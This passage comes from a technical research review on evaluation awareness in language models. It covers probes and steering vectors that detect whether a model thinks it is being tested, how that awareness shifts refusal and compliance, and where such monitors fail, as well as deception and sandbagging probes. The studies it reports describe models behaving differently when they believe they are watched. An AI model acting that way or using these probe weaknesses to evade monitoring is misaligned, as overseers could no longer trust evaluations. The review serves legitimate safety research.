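| None | 65.1% | 34.7% |
| Capability test | 10.4% | 42.6% |
| Safety test | 10.9% | 79.8% |
| Both | 7.2% | 54.1% |
| Unspecified test | 4.0% | 77.2% |

A single awareness rate hides these differences. Suppose an intervention removed all purely capability-flavoured awareness, and the affected responses then had the same refusal rate as responses without awareness. Overall refusal would fall by 0.104 × (42.6 − 34.7), or about 0.8 percentage points. Removing all purely safety-flavoured awareness instead would lower it by 0.109 × (79.8 − 34.7), or about 4.9 points. The awareness rate would fall by between 10 and 11 points in both cases.

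Zhuang and Aranguri found that, averaged over prompts, the model complied in 57.3% of the capability-flavoured responses and 25.2% of the safety-flavoured ones, a gap of 32.1 points. The gap grew to 45.5 points when they steered the model towards evaluation and shrank to 23.6 points when they steered it away.

To test for a causal effect, they inserted a sentence about being tested into reasoning that had not mentioned a test, and generated 50 continuations for each of 52 prompts. Ten of the eleven sentences they tried shifted compliance in the predicted direction. They mainly compared a sentence about testing the ability to "follow complex instructions" with one about testing "my ability to refuse", and the compliance rates differed by 21.9 points. They acknowledge that mentioning the ability to refuse is an obvious nudge to refuse, so the sentence may change behaviour through its wording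 as well as through what it implies about the test.

These results concern written reasoning, so they don't show that the model has two directions for evaluation awareness. It could have one signal for "this is a test" and another for "this request is harmful", and write about a safety test when both are strong. The same request can lead to either kind of remark, but this explanation could still hold if the model's judgement of the request's harmfulness varies between responses. Two linear probes could detect the signals under either explanation. Checking this would require training the probes on activations from responses to the same prompts, with one set labelled by kind of awareness and another by judged harm.

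### Six measures in 37 models

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* provides the broadest evidence that "evaluation awareness" is not one thing. It reports eight experiments on 37 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Nayan and colleagues asked each model to classify 500 chat transcripts as evaluation or deployment. The best model, Qwen3-14B, had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people, and 24 of the 37 models did better than chance. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, raised the AUROC by 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family. A tenfold increase in size raised it by only about 0.07, and reasoning modes made no reliable difference.

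They also gave 35 models 200 harmful requests from HarmBench and varied the framing. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests. Stating that the situation was real lowered this to 12.2%, and stating that a grader would assess the response lowered it to 13.2%. Calling the situation hypothetical hardly changed the average, but it raised compliance by 30.1 percentage points in Qwen2-7B.

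If a model became steadily more or less careful along a single scale from "real" to "test", the "real" and "graded" framings should have opposite effects. But a model with a single scale could be most careful at both ends, where either the harm would be real or a grader would be watching. Separate signals for "this has real consequences" and "someone is grading this" would explain the result equally well. *Deployment Awareness* also suggests that consequences matter more than whether a situation counts as evaluation or deployment. Two linear probes could detect both signals if they exist, but compliance rates alone cannot show whether they do.

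Nayan and colleagues then compared six measures across models, including performance on the transcripts, susceptibility to the framing of harmful requests, the AUROC of the best internal probe, and performance on prompts that separate a test's format from its purpose. Only one of the 15 pairwise rank correlations was statistically significant. Models that classified the transcripts better tended to be less easily swayed by the framing of harmful requests, with a correlation of −0.79. This correlation was −0.77 after the researchers controlled for model size and −0.74 among instruction-tuned models alone. Transcript performance correlated only weakly with the probe's AUROC (−0.11) and with performance on the prompts that separate format from purpose (−0.18).

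The weak correlations are less conclusive than the strong one. Each is based on 32 to 36 models, and with that many, a correlation has to reach about 0.34 in size to be significant at the usual 5% level. Measurement noise also pulls correlations towards zero. If r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of two measures (the shares of their variation that are not noise), then

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(r₁ r₂).

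If the two measures had reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as about 0.27 and would probably be missed. This is a particular concern for the format-controlled prompts. Even the best model scored only 0.622 on them, so much of the variation between models may be noise.

Even precise correlations across models would not show how many dimensions a single model uses. Suppose every model stores evaluation awareness along exactly one direction, but models differ in how cleanly that direction separates tests from real use and in how strongly it affects their answers. If these two properties are unrelated across models, measures of them will be uncorrelated even though each model has a one-dimensional feature. Conversely, if each model had two separate signals and better training strengthened both, measures of the two signals would be highly correlated. The study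 does show that its measures are not interchangeable, which matters to anyone relying on just one of them.

Comparing prompts within one model is more relevant. Heidari and colleagues compared probe scores with stated awareness this way and found almost no relationship, even when they read the activation at the end of the response. But they compared an internal signal with a statement, so their result doesn't show whether there are two internal signals.

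Nayan and colleagues' own steering experiment is evidence for a shared component within one model, because a single direction affected three different tasks. They added a difference-of-means direction to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at layers 4, 9 and 15 at once, steering it towards evaluation. The model's AUROC on the transcripts fell from 0.676 to 0.552, its harmful compliance on HarmBench rose by 7.5 points, and it labelled every deployment prompt in SAD as an evaluation. With a random vector of the same strength, the transcript AUROC was 0.685 and harmful compliance fell by 2.5 points.

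When the researchers steered the model towards deployment instead, its transcript AUROC fell to 0.601, but a random vector lowered it almost as much, to 0.608, so this drop is weaker evidence that the steering had a specific effect. They also report that steering at a single layer changed the AUROC by at most 0.017. They tested this in Gemma 2, Qwen2 and Qwen3 models but not in the Llama model, so the difference could come from the models as well as from the number of layers.

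### A linear probe that survives rewriting

One of the study's results bears on whether linear probes are sufficient, because a linear probe still worked on reworded items that the model itself classified less accurately. The researchers rewrote the SAD stages_oversight items, for example by adding a prefix that says the assistant is an AI undergoing testing. This prefix lowered Gemma 2 9B's accuracy at classifying the items from 57.5% to 42.7%, and a longer prefix that also describes how training could change the model's values lowered it to 33.8%. A logistic regression probe trained on the original wording still had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on held-out items in every version.

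Nayan and colleagues conclude that rewriting destroys the model's answer but not its representation. Their comparison exaggerates this contrast, because a general shift towards one answer can lower accuracy a great deal without changing the AUROC. With the shorter prefix, the model's accuracy rose by 27.5 points on testing items and fell by 57 points on deployment items. The model was mostly calling more items tests, which is a reasonable response to a prefix that mentions testing.

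Still, logistic regression is linear, so the probe's score shows that a single direction in this model separates the testing items from the deployment items almost perfectly. That leaves a non-linear probe almost nothing to improve. The choice of linear method mattered a great deal, because a difference-of-means probe stayed near chance on the same items. However, the logistic probe learned from other items in the same dataset. It may have found differences between the sources of SAD's two classes, such as topic or style, and it might fail on other kinds of test.

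### Fiction, harm and refusal

Some signals that seem to be parts of evaluation awareness may be separate features that often accompany it. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* compares nine ways of building a steering vector for Kimi-K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot. Four copy contrasts that Anthropic used on Claude models. Of these, only the contrast between fictional and real situations worked on Kimi-K2.5, and it changed the model's harmfulness along with its awareness. A new contrast, based on a nudge towards evaluation awareness, could raise or lower awareness, and it reduced harm at every steering strength.

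A linear account can explain the first vector. If a is the direction for awareness and b the direction for harmfulness, the contrast between fiction and reality may produce a + c·b for some number c, so adding this vector changes both. Subtracting c·b would leave a vector for awareness alone. The nudge vector doesn't fit this account so easily. If it contained some of b, steering one way would increase harm and steering the other way would reduce it, but harm fell both ways. Steering in either direction might reduce harm for another reason, such as making the model generally less able to carry out its plan.

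In a model fine-tuned to behave differently under evaluation, the same study divides a steering direction into "context" probes, which track whether the model recognises its situation, and "behaviour" probes, which track what it decides to do. Steering along one context probe made the model act more as it does in tests, without a proportional increase in statements about being tested. Recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on it may therefore need separate readouts, although all the readouts in this experiment are linear.

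In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) examined the link with refusal in more detail. They use "neuron" to mean a small unit inside a layer that adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by a single number called its activation. They looked for the neurons whose activations differed most between sentences that mention a test and the rest of the same reasoning, and fixed each neuron's activation at its average outside such sentences.

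Fixing 5,000 neurons reduced stated awareness to at most 1.4%, from between 12.6% and 51.8% depending on the model and benchmark. Refusal also fell in QwQ-32B, the model studied most closely. The loss of stated awareness cannot explain all of this drop, because refusal fell even on questions where the model mentioned no test with or without the intervention. On these questions, fixing 30,000 neurons lowered the refusal rate from 56.5% to 46.4%, while fixing random neurons lowered it only to 54.5%.

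To separate the two effects, the researchers used a direction r̂ for refusal, of length one. If Δ is the change that the intervention makes to a layer's output, they replaced it with

Δ′ = Δ − (r̂·Δ) r̂,

which removes the part of the change that lies along r̂. Statements about tests remained rare, but some of the lost refusal returned. They attribute 48% to 57% of the drop in refusal to this direction, and only 4% to 10% to the missing statements. The remaining 39% to 47% could come from weaker unverbalised awareness or from other internal changes.

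A linear operation thus separates awareness from about half of the effect on refusal. The rest could also be linear, because refusal may depend on further directions, as Feng and colleagues point out. Their result also complicates the finding that safety-flavoured awareness predicts refusal, because if the same neurons contribute to both, part of that relationship may come from refusal itself. A probe that learned to detect refusal could appear to detect awareness well on safety tests but fail on mathematics problems.

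### Deception probes as a parallel

Researchers who build probes for deception have already compared one general probe with several specialised ones. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained logistic regression probes on Gemma 2 9B. Each probe learned to distinguish activations under an honest instruction from activations under a dishonest one, while the model's answer stayed the same. Sixteen of the probes targeted particular kinds of deception, such as concealment, bluffing or lying under pressure. The average results over ten datasets were:

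| Probe | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Generic honest/deceptive instruction | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate validation examples | 0.721 |
| Best specialised probe for each dataset, chosen afterwards | 0.797 |

The last figure is optimistic, because the researchers chose the best of many probes using the same results they report. Their other checks suggest that some of the gain is real. The probe they chose on one half of a dataset was also the best on the other half in 45% of cases, compared with 6.25% for a random choice among 16. On artificial datasets, each containing a known kind of deception, the matching probe beat the generic one in 12 of 16 cases. It was among the top three in 8 of the 16, whereas a random ranking of 16 probes would put it there in about three.

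Natarajan and colleagues sorted probes by how closely their scores agreed, and the probes for sixteen kinds of deception fell into four groups. Within one group of six, which included the probes for evasion, exaggeration and forgery, the correlations between scores ranged from 0.84 to 0.97. Evaluation awareness could likewise need more than one probe, but far fewer than the number of categories researchers can name.

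Linear probes trained directly on each dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. For those nine, the information was therefore linearly readable, and the difficulty was finding one direction that worked across all the datasets. As with the SAD items, these probes may rely partly on peculiarities of each dataset.

Taking the highest score from several linear probes can separate examples that averaging their scores cannot. An average is another weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, so it is still a single linear probe. Suppose one probe detects capability tests and another detects safety tests, and their scores are (1, 0) for a capability test, (0, 1) for a safety test and (0.5, 0.5) for an ordinary chat that slightly resembles both. Any weighted sum of the two scores gives the chat the average of the two tests' results, so it can't place the chat below both. The highest score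 is 1 for each test and 0.5 for the chat, which separates them. This rule is non-linear, but it requires only linear probes and a comparison of their scores.

Each extra probe also adds false alarms. If five probes each flag 1% of ordinary prompts, and their errors are independent, at least one of them will flag about 4.9% of ordinary prompts (1 − 0.99⁵). A fair comparison with a single probe therefore needs stricter cut-offs for the five, so that both systems flag the same share of ordinary prompts.

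## The case that the training prompts are at fault, not the probe's shape

A probe learns whatever distinguishes its two sets of training texts. If every test in the training set is a multiple-choice question and every ordinary prompt is a chat message, a probe can separate them perfectly by detecting multiple-choice questions. Such a probe will miss a test that reads like a chat, and it will raise a false alarm when a user pastes in a multiple-choice question. There is no reason to expect a neural network trained on the same texts to do better, because it can also separate them perfectly by format. On this view, the way to fix a failing probe is to improve its training prompts.

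A simple model shows how the failure arises. Suppose a language model writes a prompt's format as F (benchmark) or −F (casual) along one direction, and its context as C (test) or −C (deployment) along a perpendicular one. The usual training set contains only two of the four combinations: tests in benchmark format, at (F, C), and deployment prompts in casual format, at (−F, −C). The difference of means points along (F, C), with a cut-off at zero. Up to scale, the other two combinations then score

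- F² − C² for a deployment prompt in benchmark format, at (F, −C)
- C² − F² for a casual test, at (−F, C).

The probe gets both right if the model represents context more strongly than format, and both wrong if it represents format more strongly. Regularised logistic regression behaves the same way when the two training clusters are tight, because the direction that separates two points by the widest margin is the line joining them.

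A more flexible probe doesn't solve this problem, because format and context always agree in the training set. Any rule based on context fits the labels exactly as well as the same rule based on format. The product of format and context, which only a non-linear probe can compute, has the same value for every training example, so it doesn't help predict the labels.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) compared linear and non-linear probes on such a shortcut, although their probes detect harmful requests, not tests. They trained the probes on harmful requests and ordinary instructions, then made the harmful requests harmless while keeping their structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". On activations from Gemma-3-4b-it, two linear classifiers and a neural network with 100 hidden units were all 99.0% accurate on the original task. Their accuracy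 fell to between about 23% and 30% on the harmless rewrites, which means each still flagged at least 70% of them as harmful.

Rewording these prompts again to remove the structure they shared with the harmful requests raised accuracy to 82.7% for one of the linear probes and 90.2% for the network. The network therefore depended somewhat less on structure, but it had learned the same shortcut. The information it needed was probably available, because the language models that Wang and colleagues tested classified the original prompts with at least 96.5% accuracy when asked directly.

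Probes that judge medical answers gave a similar result. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes on textbook-style text and tested them on other styles. A small neural network gained only 0.037 AUROC on average over logistic regression, and the confidence intervals overlapped in 15 of 16 conditions. On the hardest style, the simplest probe, a difference of means, beat logistic regression by 0.070.

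### Four combinations of format and context

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested this explanation on evaluation awareness itself, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The study includes all four combinations of format and context:

- Benchmark-format tests are questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K.
- Casual tests are the opening lines of dialogues in MuTual, a benchmark of reasoning about conversations.
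- Casual deployment prompts are the opening messages of real chats in the ShareGPT collection.
- Benchmark-format deployment prompts are ShareGPT messages that another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems.

Devbunova trained logistic regression probes on the activation at each prompt's last token. The standard probe learned only from benchmark-format tests and casual deployment prompts, with 1,076 of each and matching lengths. The paired probe learned from 80% of the prompts in all four sets, and Devbunova tested it on the remaining 20%. At layer 24, the probes classified these shares of each set as evaluation:

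| Probe | Benchmark-format tests | Casual tests | Casual deployment | Benchmark-format deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Paired | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The standard probe made both errors that the simple model predicts when format is the stronger signal. The results were nearly the same at every layer reported, from 8 to 31. The probe responded more to structure than to tone, since it flagged almost none of the deployment prompts that DeepSeek-V3 had rewritten in an academic style without a benchmark template. Some of the benchmark-style rewrites had included answers by mistake. Removing these raised the share that the probe flagged from 55–70% to about 94%, so the leaked answers had been hiding part of the effect.

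These results count against the need for a non-linear probe. The two probes have the same shape and use the same activations, yet changing the training examples cut false alarms on benchmark-format deployment prompts from 94.5% to 7.2%. If no flat boundary could separate the tests from the deployment prompts, no choice of training examples would have helped. The simple model also explains the improvement. With four sets of equal size, format averages out within each class, so the class means are (0, C) and (0, −C), which differ only along context.

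### Limits of the two-by-two design

The paired probe's success is weaker evidence that the model represents context. Each of the four sets comes from its own source, and the test prompts come from the same sources as the training prompts. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a flat boundary can divide four tight clusters in almost any way, including by the product of format and context. A linear probe might therefore have done just as well if the four sets had been labelled arbitrarily. A control task could check this.

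The probes could also rely on differences between the prompt sources. DeepSeek-V3 wrote all the benchmark-format deployment prompts and none of the benchmark-format tests, so the probe could detect that model's phrasing. The casual tests are shorter than the casual deployment prompts because Devbunova matched lengths only for the two sets that the standard probe used. The first line of a dialogue may also contain nothing that marks it as part of a test. If so, the standard probe was right to treat these lines as ordinary text, and the paired probe's 100% suggests that it recognised MuTual. A stronger test would be to train the probe without MuTual and then apply it to conversational tests from a source absent from its training data.

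In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) used probes that identified three kinds of reasoning in Qwen3-14B with 100% accuracy. Accuracy fell to chance once the researchers removed the effects of source, number of answer options and response length. But each kind of reasoning came from a single benchmark, so removing the effect of source also removed the label. The perfect score is therefore weak evidence that the probes detected the kind of reasoning, but the fall to chance doesn't show that the model represents all three kinds identically.

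The two-by-two design also counts deployment prompts in benchmark format as deployment, but the model may treat them as tests. When Nayan and colleagues asked models to classify prompts from the same four sets, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an AUROC of only 0.491 and relied mostly on format. If this model treats benchmark format as evidence of a test, the standard probe's 94.5% correctly reflects how the model represents these prompts, and is an error only relative to the official label. Training the probe to ignore format could then make it better at predicting the label but worse at measuring the model's evaluation awareness.

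Balanced training also didn't help with safety tests. Both probes classified all 920 prompts from HarmBench and AdvBench, a similar collection of harmful requests, as deployment. Users might send such requests, so the model may not have recognised them as tests either.

Nguyen and colleagues relied on a probe trained on Simple Contrastive pairs, not the standard probe. These pairs differ only in the assistant's answer, so a benchmark format can't distinguish the two classes during training, although it can still affect the score on other prompts. Devbunova used only linear probes on a single model with 8 billion parameters, and states that the study "does not rule out non-linear or distributed representations of evaluation awareness".

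### Thirty-six framings of the same tasks

A probe's direction can depend heavily on the wording of its prompts, even when their format and source are constant. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) wrote six framings that present a task as an evaluation, such as a trial that an oversight team monitors, and six that present it as deployment, such as a private chat or one step in an agent's work for a user. Noël paired each evaluation framing with each deployment framing, which gave 36 pairs, and kept the task text the same within each pair. Noël then computed a difference-of-means direction for every pair in ten models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters.

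The choice of tasks hardly affected the direction. Two directions from the same pair of framings, built from separate halves of the tasks, had a cosine of 0.9995, and a direction built from a single task had a cosine of 0.9925 with the one from the full set. But directions from different pairs of framings had an average cosine of only 0.3749 (an angle of about 68 degrees). This average was similar, at 0.3520, when Noël used only the last token, so the framings don't dominate merely because they contribute many tokens to the average over tokens.

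Noël then scored each direction by how far its AUROC on SAD stages_oversight was from 0.5 at the best layer. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, differences between models that held across framings and test items accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the score. The reliability of the comparison, which would be 1 if differences in scores reflected only differences between models, was 0.018 with one pair of framings. Because the framings ranked the models differently, unlimited test items would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited framings would raise it to 0.541.

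The 0.8% figure comes from four models in one family. The same analysis gave 3.2% for Qwen3 and 13.1% for OLMo-2, which is still a small share. Undocumented details of the scoring procedure also matter. Noël tried 12 versions that all fit the published description but differed, for example, in which layers and tokens they included, and the choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the variance. Deception probes are similarly sensitive to their training prompts. Natarajan and colleagues attribute 70.6% of the variation in performance among 2,000 probes to the design of the system prompt.

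### A direction without content

Noël also tested how well a direction scores when it has nothing to do with evaluation. Noël took published contrastive pairs, randomly swapped which text in each pair was labelled "testing", and computed the difference of means as usual. Across four Qwen2.5 models, each with two ways of presenting the prompt, the AUROCs of these random-label directions were between 70% and 116% as far from chance (0.5) as the published AUROCs. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the published AUROC is 0.690, which is 0.190 from chance. The random-label directions were on average 0.220 from chance with one presentation and 0.203 with the other.

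They score so well partly because only the best of many layers counts, and because an AUROC of 0.3 counts as much as one of 0.7. But the two classes in SAD also differ in wording. A classifier that only counts words predicts the labels with an AUROC of 0.993, using words such as "choices" and "would" for testing and "write" and "message" for deployment. This difference in wording could also explain the AUROC of at least 0.98 that Nayan and colleagues obtained from a logistic probe trained on SAD items.

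When classes differ this much, even a random direction separates them to some extent. Let δ be the difference between the class means and Σ the covariance within a class, in a space of d dimensions. Projected onto a random direction of length one, the squared gap between the means is |δ|²/d on average, and the variance within a class is tr(Σ)/d, where tr(Σ) is the sum of the variances of all the coordinates. The number of dimensions cancels, which gives

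AUROC ≈ Φ( √(|δ|² / tr(Σ)) / √2 ).

For Noël's models, this formula predicts an average single-layer AUROC of 0.570 when each AUROC below 0.5 is subtracted from 1. The measured value was 0.599.

This makes the random directions in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment a weaker control than they seem. A random direction is as likely to score 0.4 as 0.6, so individual directions can separate substantially even though the average is 0.517. Their best probe's 0.829 is well above any of these figures, but Noël did not run the content-free control on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Noël's criticism is about how researchers measure evaluation awareness, and it leaves open whether models represent it.

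### Does evaluation awareness grow with model size?

The sensitivity to framing helps explain why two papers disagree about scale. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* reports that evaluation awareness rises with model size across 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, by Archit Manek, finds no such rise, and a decline in Gemma 2.

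Noël could produce either trend in the same four models by changing the framings. Over the 36 pairs, the correlation between the score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, with 21 positive values and 15 negative ones. The three pairs below all present the test as a monitored trial and differ only in how they describe deployment. The scores are distances from an AUROC of 0.5:

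| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Request to a production service | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A correlation based on four models could easily be noise. To check, Noël estimated each pair's trend separately on two halves of the test items. The two sets of trends correlated at 0.776, which corresponds to about 0.87 for the full set of items. The trends therefore depend on the framings in a repeatable way. Both published correlations fall within the range that the 36 pairs produced.

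This shows that the choice of prompt can reverse the trend, but not that it caused the disagreement between these two studies. Both built their directions from the same 203 entries of Simple Contrastive. They tested different models, sharing only the Gemma and Llama families and using different generations of each. They may also have put different text around the entries, which can affect scores. Chaudhary and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B's peak score was substantially higher with its default chat template than with two alternatives. Manek's released code contains two ways of presenting the prompts, and Noël found no record of which one produced the published results.

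The studies also disagree about whether to include Qwen. Chaudhary and colleagues left it out of their main analysis because its scores didn't rise with model size, and they suspected that the models had seen evaluation data in training. Manek gave models the first 60% of SAD items and found no sign that they could reproduce the rest. Noël adds that contamination should raise a model's score whatever the framing, but the smaller Qwen2.5 models outscored the larger ones with exactly half of the 36 pairs. Contamination is still possible, but scores that don't rise with size are not good evidence of it.

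Noël's corrections weakened the upward trend less than they weakened Manek's main finding, that the best layer moves from late to early as models grow. Subtracting the score expected from picking the best of many layers reduced the correlation in Chaudhary and colleagues' data only from 0.600 to 0.561, although Noël could not run the content-free control on those models. When Noël resampled the test items, the best layer typically varied across 26% of the model's depth, and in one case across 83%, so its position is too uncertain to support Manek's conclusion.

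A low linear-probe score in a large model can look like evidence of non-linear storage, and Manek suggests that non-linear probes might find information in layers where linear probes score poorly. But linear probes with other framings are worth trying before drawing that conclusion about the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, whose AUROC was only 0.586. Noël tested only the smallest Gemma 2 model, so nobody knows whether other framings would help in the larger one. Deception probes may offer a precedent. In one study their performance also fell with model size, but according to a summary on OpenTrain AI, the decline disappeared when the researchers trained the probes on text in more varied styles.

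### One shared axis or a subspace?

The average cosine of 0.37 could mean that every framing adds irrelevant wording effects to one shared axis, or that different framings capture different parts of a larger subspace. Noël attributes 27.3% of the variance in the 36 directions to a component they all share, 39.9% to the evaluation framing and 31.5% to the deployment framing.

These shares also give the expected cosine between any two directions. It is about 0.27 + 0.40 = 0.67 if they share an evaluation framing, 0.27 + 0.32 = 0.59 if they share a deployment framing, and 0.27 if they share neither. Each of the 36 directions shares its evaluation framing with 5 others, its deployment framing with another 5, and neither with the remaining 25. The weighted average is 0.375, which matches Noël's measurement. But two research groups that each write both framings themselves should expect a cosine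 closer to 0.27, or an angle of about 74 degrees.

The shared component is a single axis, and averaging over framings brings a probe closer to it. A direction from one pair has an expected cosine of about √0.273 = 0.52 with this axis. Averaging over six framings of each kind divides the variance due to framing by six, which raises the cosine to

√(0.273 / (0.273 + 0.714/6)) ≈ 0.83.

The resulting probe is still linear, so this remedy requires only more prompts.

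The remaining variance would be irrelevant if it came only from the wording of the framings, but they also describe different situations, such as a leaderboard, a certification and a red-team exercise (in which testers try to provoke misbehaviour). A model might represent these as different kinds of test, which would support the view that evaluation awareness has several components. Noël wrote only one text for each situation, so the situation and its wording always change together. Testing several paraphrases of each would separate the two. The variance would reflect the kind of test if paraphrases of the same situation gave similar directions and different situations did not, and wording if the paraphrases differed just as much.

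Neither result would show that the representation is non-linear. Each direction is the mean for one evaluation framing minus the mean for one deployment framing, so it splits into a part for each framing even if the means lie on a curve.

Cosines are also a poor guide to whether two probes agree in practice. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, recommend weighting the comparison by the covariance Σ of the test activations:

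uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu · vᵀΣv)

This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Suppose the probes' directions are (0.83, 0.56) and (0.83, −0.56), which have a cosine of about 0.37. If the activations have a variance of 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second, the scores have a correlation of 0.99 and the probes are nearly interchangeable. If the variances are swapped, the correlation is −0.96 and the probes rank prompts in almost opposite orders.

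Ying and colleagues trained logistic probes on 24 datasets, none of them about evaluation awareness, and tested each probe on the other datasets in the same domain. The ordinary cosine explained between 6% and 72% of the variation in AUROC, depending on the model, layer and domain, while the weighted cosine explained at least 93%. For difference-of-means probes like Noël's, the weighted cosine explained 79%. Noël's directions may therefore be more or less alike than the ordinary cosine suggests, and correlating their scores on the same prompts would show which.

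A property can be linearly readable within each dataset even if its direction really differs between them. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) studied probes that predict whether a model's answers are correct. These probes often failed on new kinds of task. Linear probes trained on each dataset separately still performed well, but their directions differed.

### Removing the text that gives the answer away

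Training text can also state the property that a probe is supposed to detect. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* examined probes for sandbagging, sycophancy and bias. Some of the probes read tokens that revealed the behaviour, such as a system prompt that requested it or reasoning that described it. Filtering out these tokens lowered the AUROC by 0.08 to 0.38. On models trained to show a behaviour without mentioning it, the AUROC was 0.58 for bias and 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.74 and 0.89 in the unfiltered tests.

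A score of 0.51 means this probe found almost nothing, which could have several explanations. The probe may have learned to detect the instruction to sandbag, which would be a fault in its training prompts. A model trained to sandbag may also represent the behaviour differently from a model that follows an instruction. Or the signal may be present in a form that a linear probe can't detect. These explanations can't be distinguished from this comparison because it involves only linear probes.

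A probe's AUROC can collapse even when the information remains. In *The Illusion of Intent*, removing the most predictive words from prompts lowered the AUROC of probes for malicious intent from 1.0 to below 0.10, where chance is 0.5. The probes scored malicious prompts below harmless ones in more than 90% of pairs, so reversing the score would give an AUROC above 0.90. The remaining text still distinguished the classes, but in the opposite direction from the one the probes had learned.

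The clearest comparison of training texts for evaluation awareness comes from a model that Donnelly and colleagues trained to mark evaluations with a section sign. On WildChat, the direction from Hua and colleagues' 16 pairs predicted the sign no better than chance, but a difference of means taken from reasoning that mentions a test reached an AUROC of 0.794 at the same position. The other three sets of explicit contrasts that Donnelly and colleagues tried also scored below chance there.

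Better training text did not help on every set of prompts. The probe trained on reasoning scored only 0.512 and 0.527 on two sets designed to study evaluation awareness, and both confidence intervals included chance. A non-linear probe would have the most room to do better than a linear one on prompts like these.

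## Quadratic, polynomial and neural-network probes

Linear and non-linear probes can take the same input, a single activation from one token or averaged over a prompt, and differ only in how they turn it into a score. Researchers have tried quadratic probes, higher-degree polynomials and small neural networks on deception, harmful requests and several other features. These probes usually beat linear ones by a few points or not at all, except on labels that researchers constructed by multiplying variables together. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for evaluation awareness.

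### Quadratic probes

A quadratic probe adds products of coordinates to the linear score:

s(h) = b + w·h + hᵀWh

The last term is the sum of W_ij·h_i·h_j over all pairs of coordinates, including each coordinate with itself. If the matrix W is zero, the probe is linear. With a suitable W, the score can be the product of two signals, the square of a projection, or the distance from a point. A quadratic probe can therefore handle the four corners, the shared food-and-country axis, and the alternating quarters of a circle, all of which linear probes fail on.

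A quadratic probe can also miss differences between classes. Its score is a weighted sum of the coordinates and their pairwise products, so the equal-means theorem from *LEACE* applies to the products as well as the coordinates. If every coordinate and every product has the same average in both classes, no quadratic probe can do better than a constant guess under a convex loss. A circle divided into six equal arcs with alternating labels meets this condition, and separating its classes requires cubic terms.

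Quadratic probes are ideal when both classes are normally distributed but vary in different ways. With covariance matrices Σ₁ for testing and Σ₀ for deployment, the best possible score has

W = ½(Σ₀⁻¹ − Σ₁⁻¹),

which is zero when the covariances are equal. This could matter for evaluation awareness, because benchmark questions written to a few templates probably resemble one another more than users' messages do. But a quadratic probe could exploit that by flagging whatever lies close to the templates, and then miss tests written in another style.

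### Products of two projections

W has far too many entries to estimate without constraints from a few hundred prompts. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's activations have 8,192 coordinates, which gives 8,192 × 8,193 / 2 = 33,558,528 distinct second-order coefficients, or about 84,000 for each of the 400 items in SAD stages_oversight.

A low-rank quadratic probe allows only a few products of two projections:

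s(h) = b + w·h + Σ_r α_r (u_r·h + p_r)(v_r·h + q_r)

The two vectors in a single product contain 16,384 numbers. One product can multiply any two signals, whatever their directions. Computing the squared distance from the centre of a plane, x² + y², takes two products.

### Small neural networks

The usual neural-network probe has one layer of hidden units between the activation and the score:

s(h) = c + Σ_k a_k · max(0, w_k·h + b_k)

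Each hidden unit is a linear probe whose negative outputs are set to zero. The network adds up the units' outputs with weights a_k, so its boundary consists of flat pieces joined at angles. With enough units, it can approximate any continuous score over a bounded region. Two units are enough to tell whether two signals x and y, each 1 or −1, agree, because max(0, x + y) + max(0, −x − y) equals |x + y|, which is 2 when they agree and 0 when they differ.

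The number of parameters for an activation with 8,192 coordinates depends heavily on the shape:

| Probe | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Linear | 8,193 |
| Linear plus one product of two projections | 24,580 |
| Neural network with 128 hidden units | 1,048,833 |
| Full quadratic | 33,566,721 |

Even the linear probe has about 20 parameters for each SAD item. Unless the 400 activations are affinely dependent, a linear boundary can fit any labels assigned to them, including random ones. A perfect score on the training items is therefore not evidence that any of these probes has found a real pattern. The penalty on large weights and the score on held-out prompts matter instead.

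Computing time is a smaller obstacle than the table suggests. Researchers can fit a penalised quadratic probe without listing its coefficients, by computing (a·b + 1)² for every pair of training activations a and b. For 400 items, that means 160,000 values, which are quick to compute. But this method doesn't supply the information needed to distinguish products of activation coordinates that help predict the label from those that match it by chance.

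### Averaging over tokens

A non-linear probe, unlike a linear one, can give different results depending on whether one averages the tokens' scores or their activations. Suppose, for example, that two tokens lie at −2 and 2 on some axis and the probe squares the position. The average of the two scores is 4, but the score of the average position is 0.

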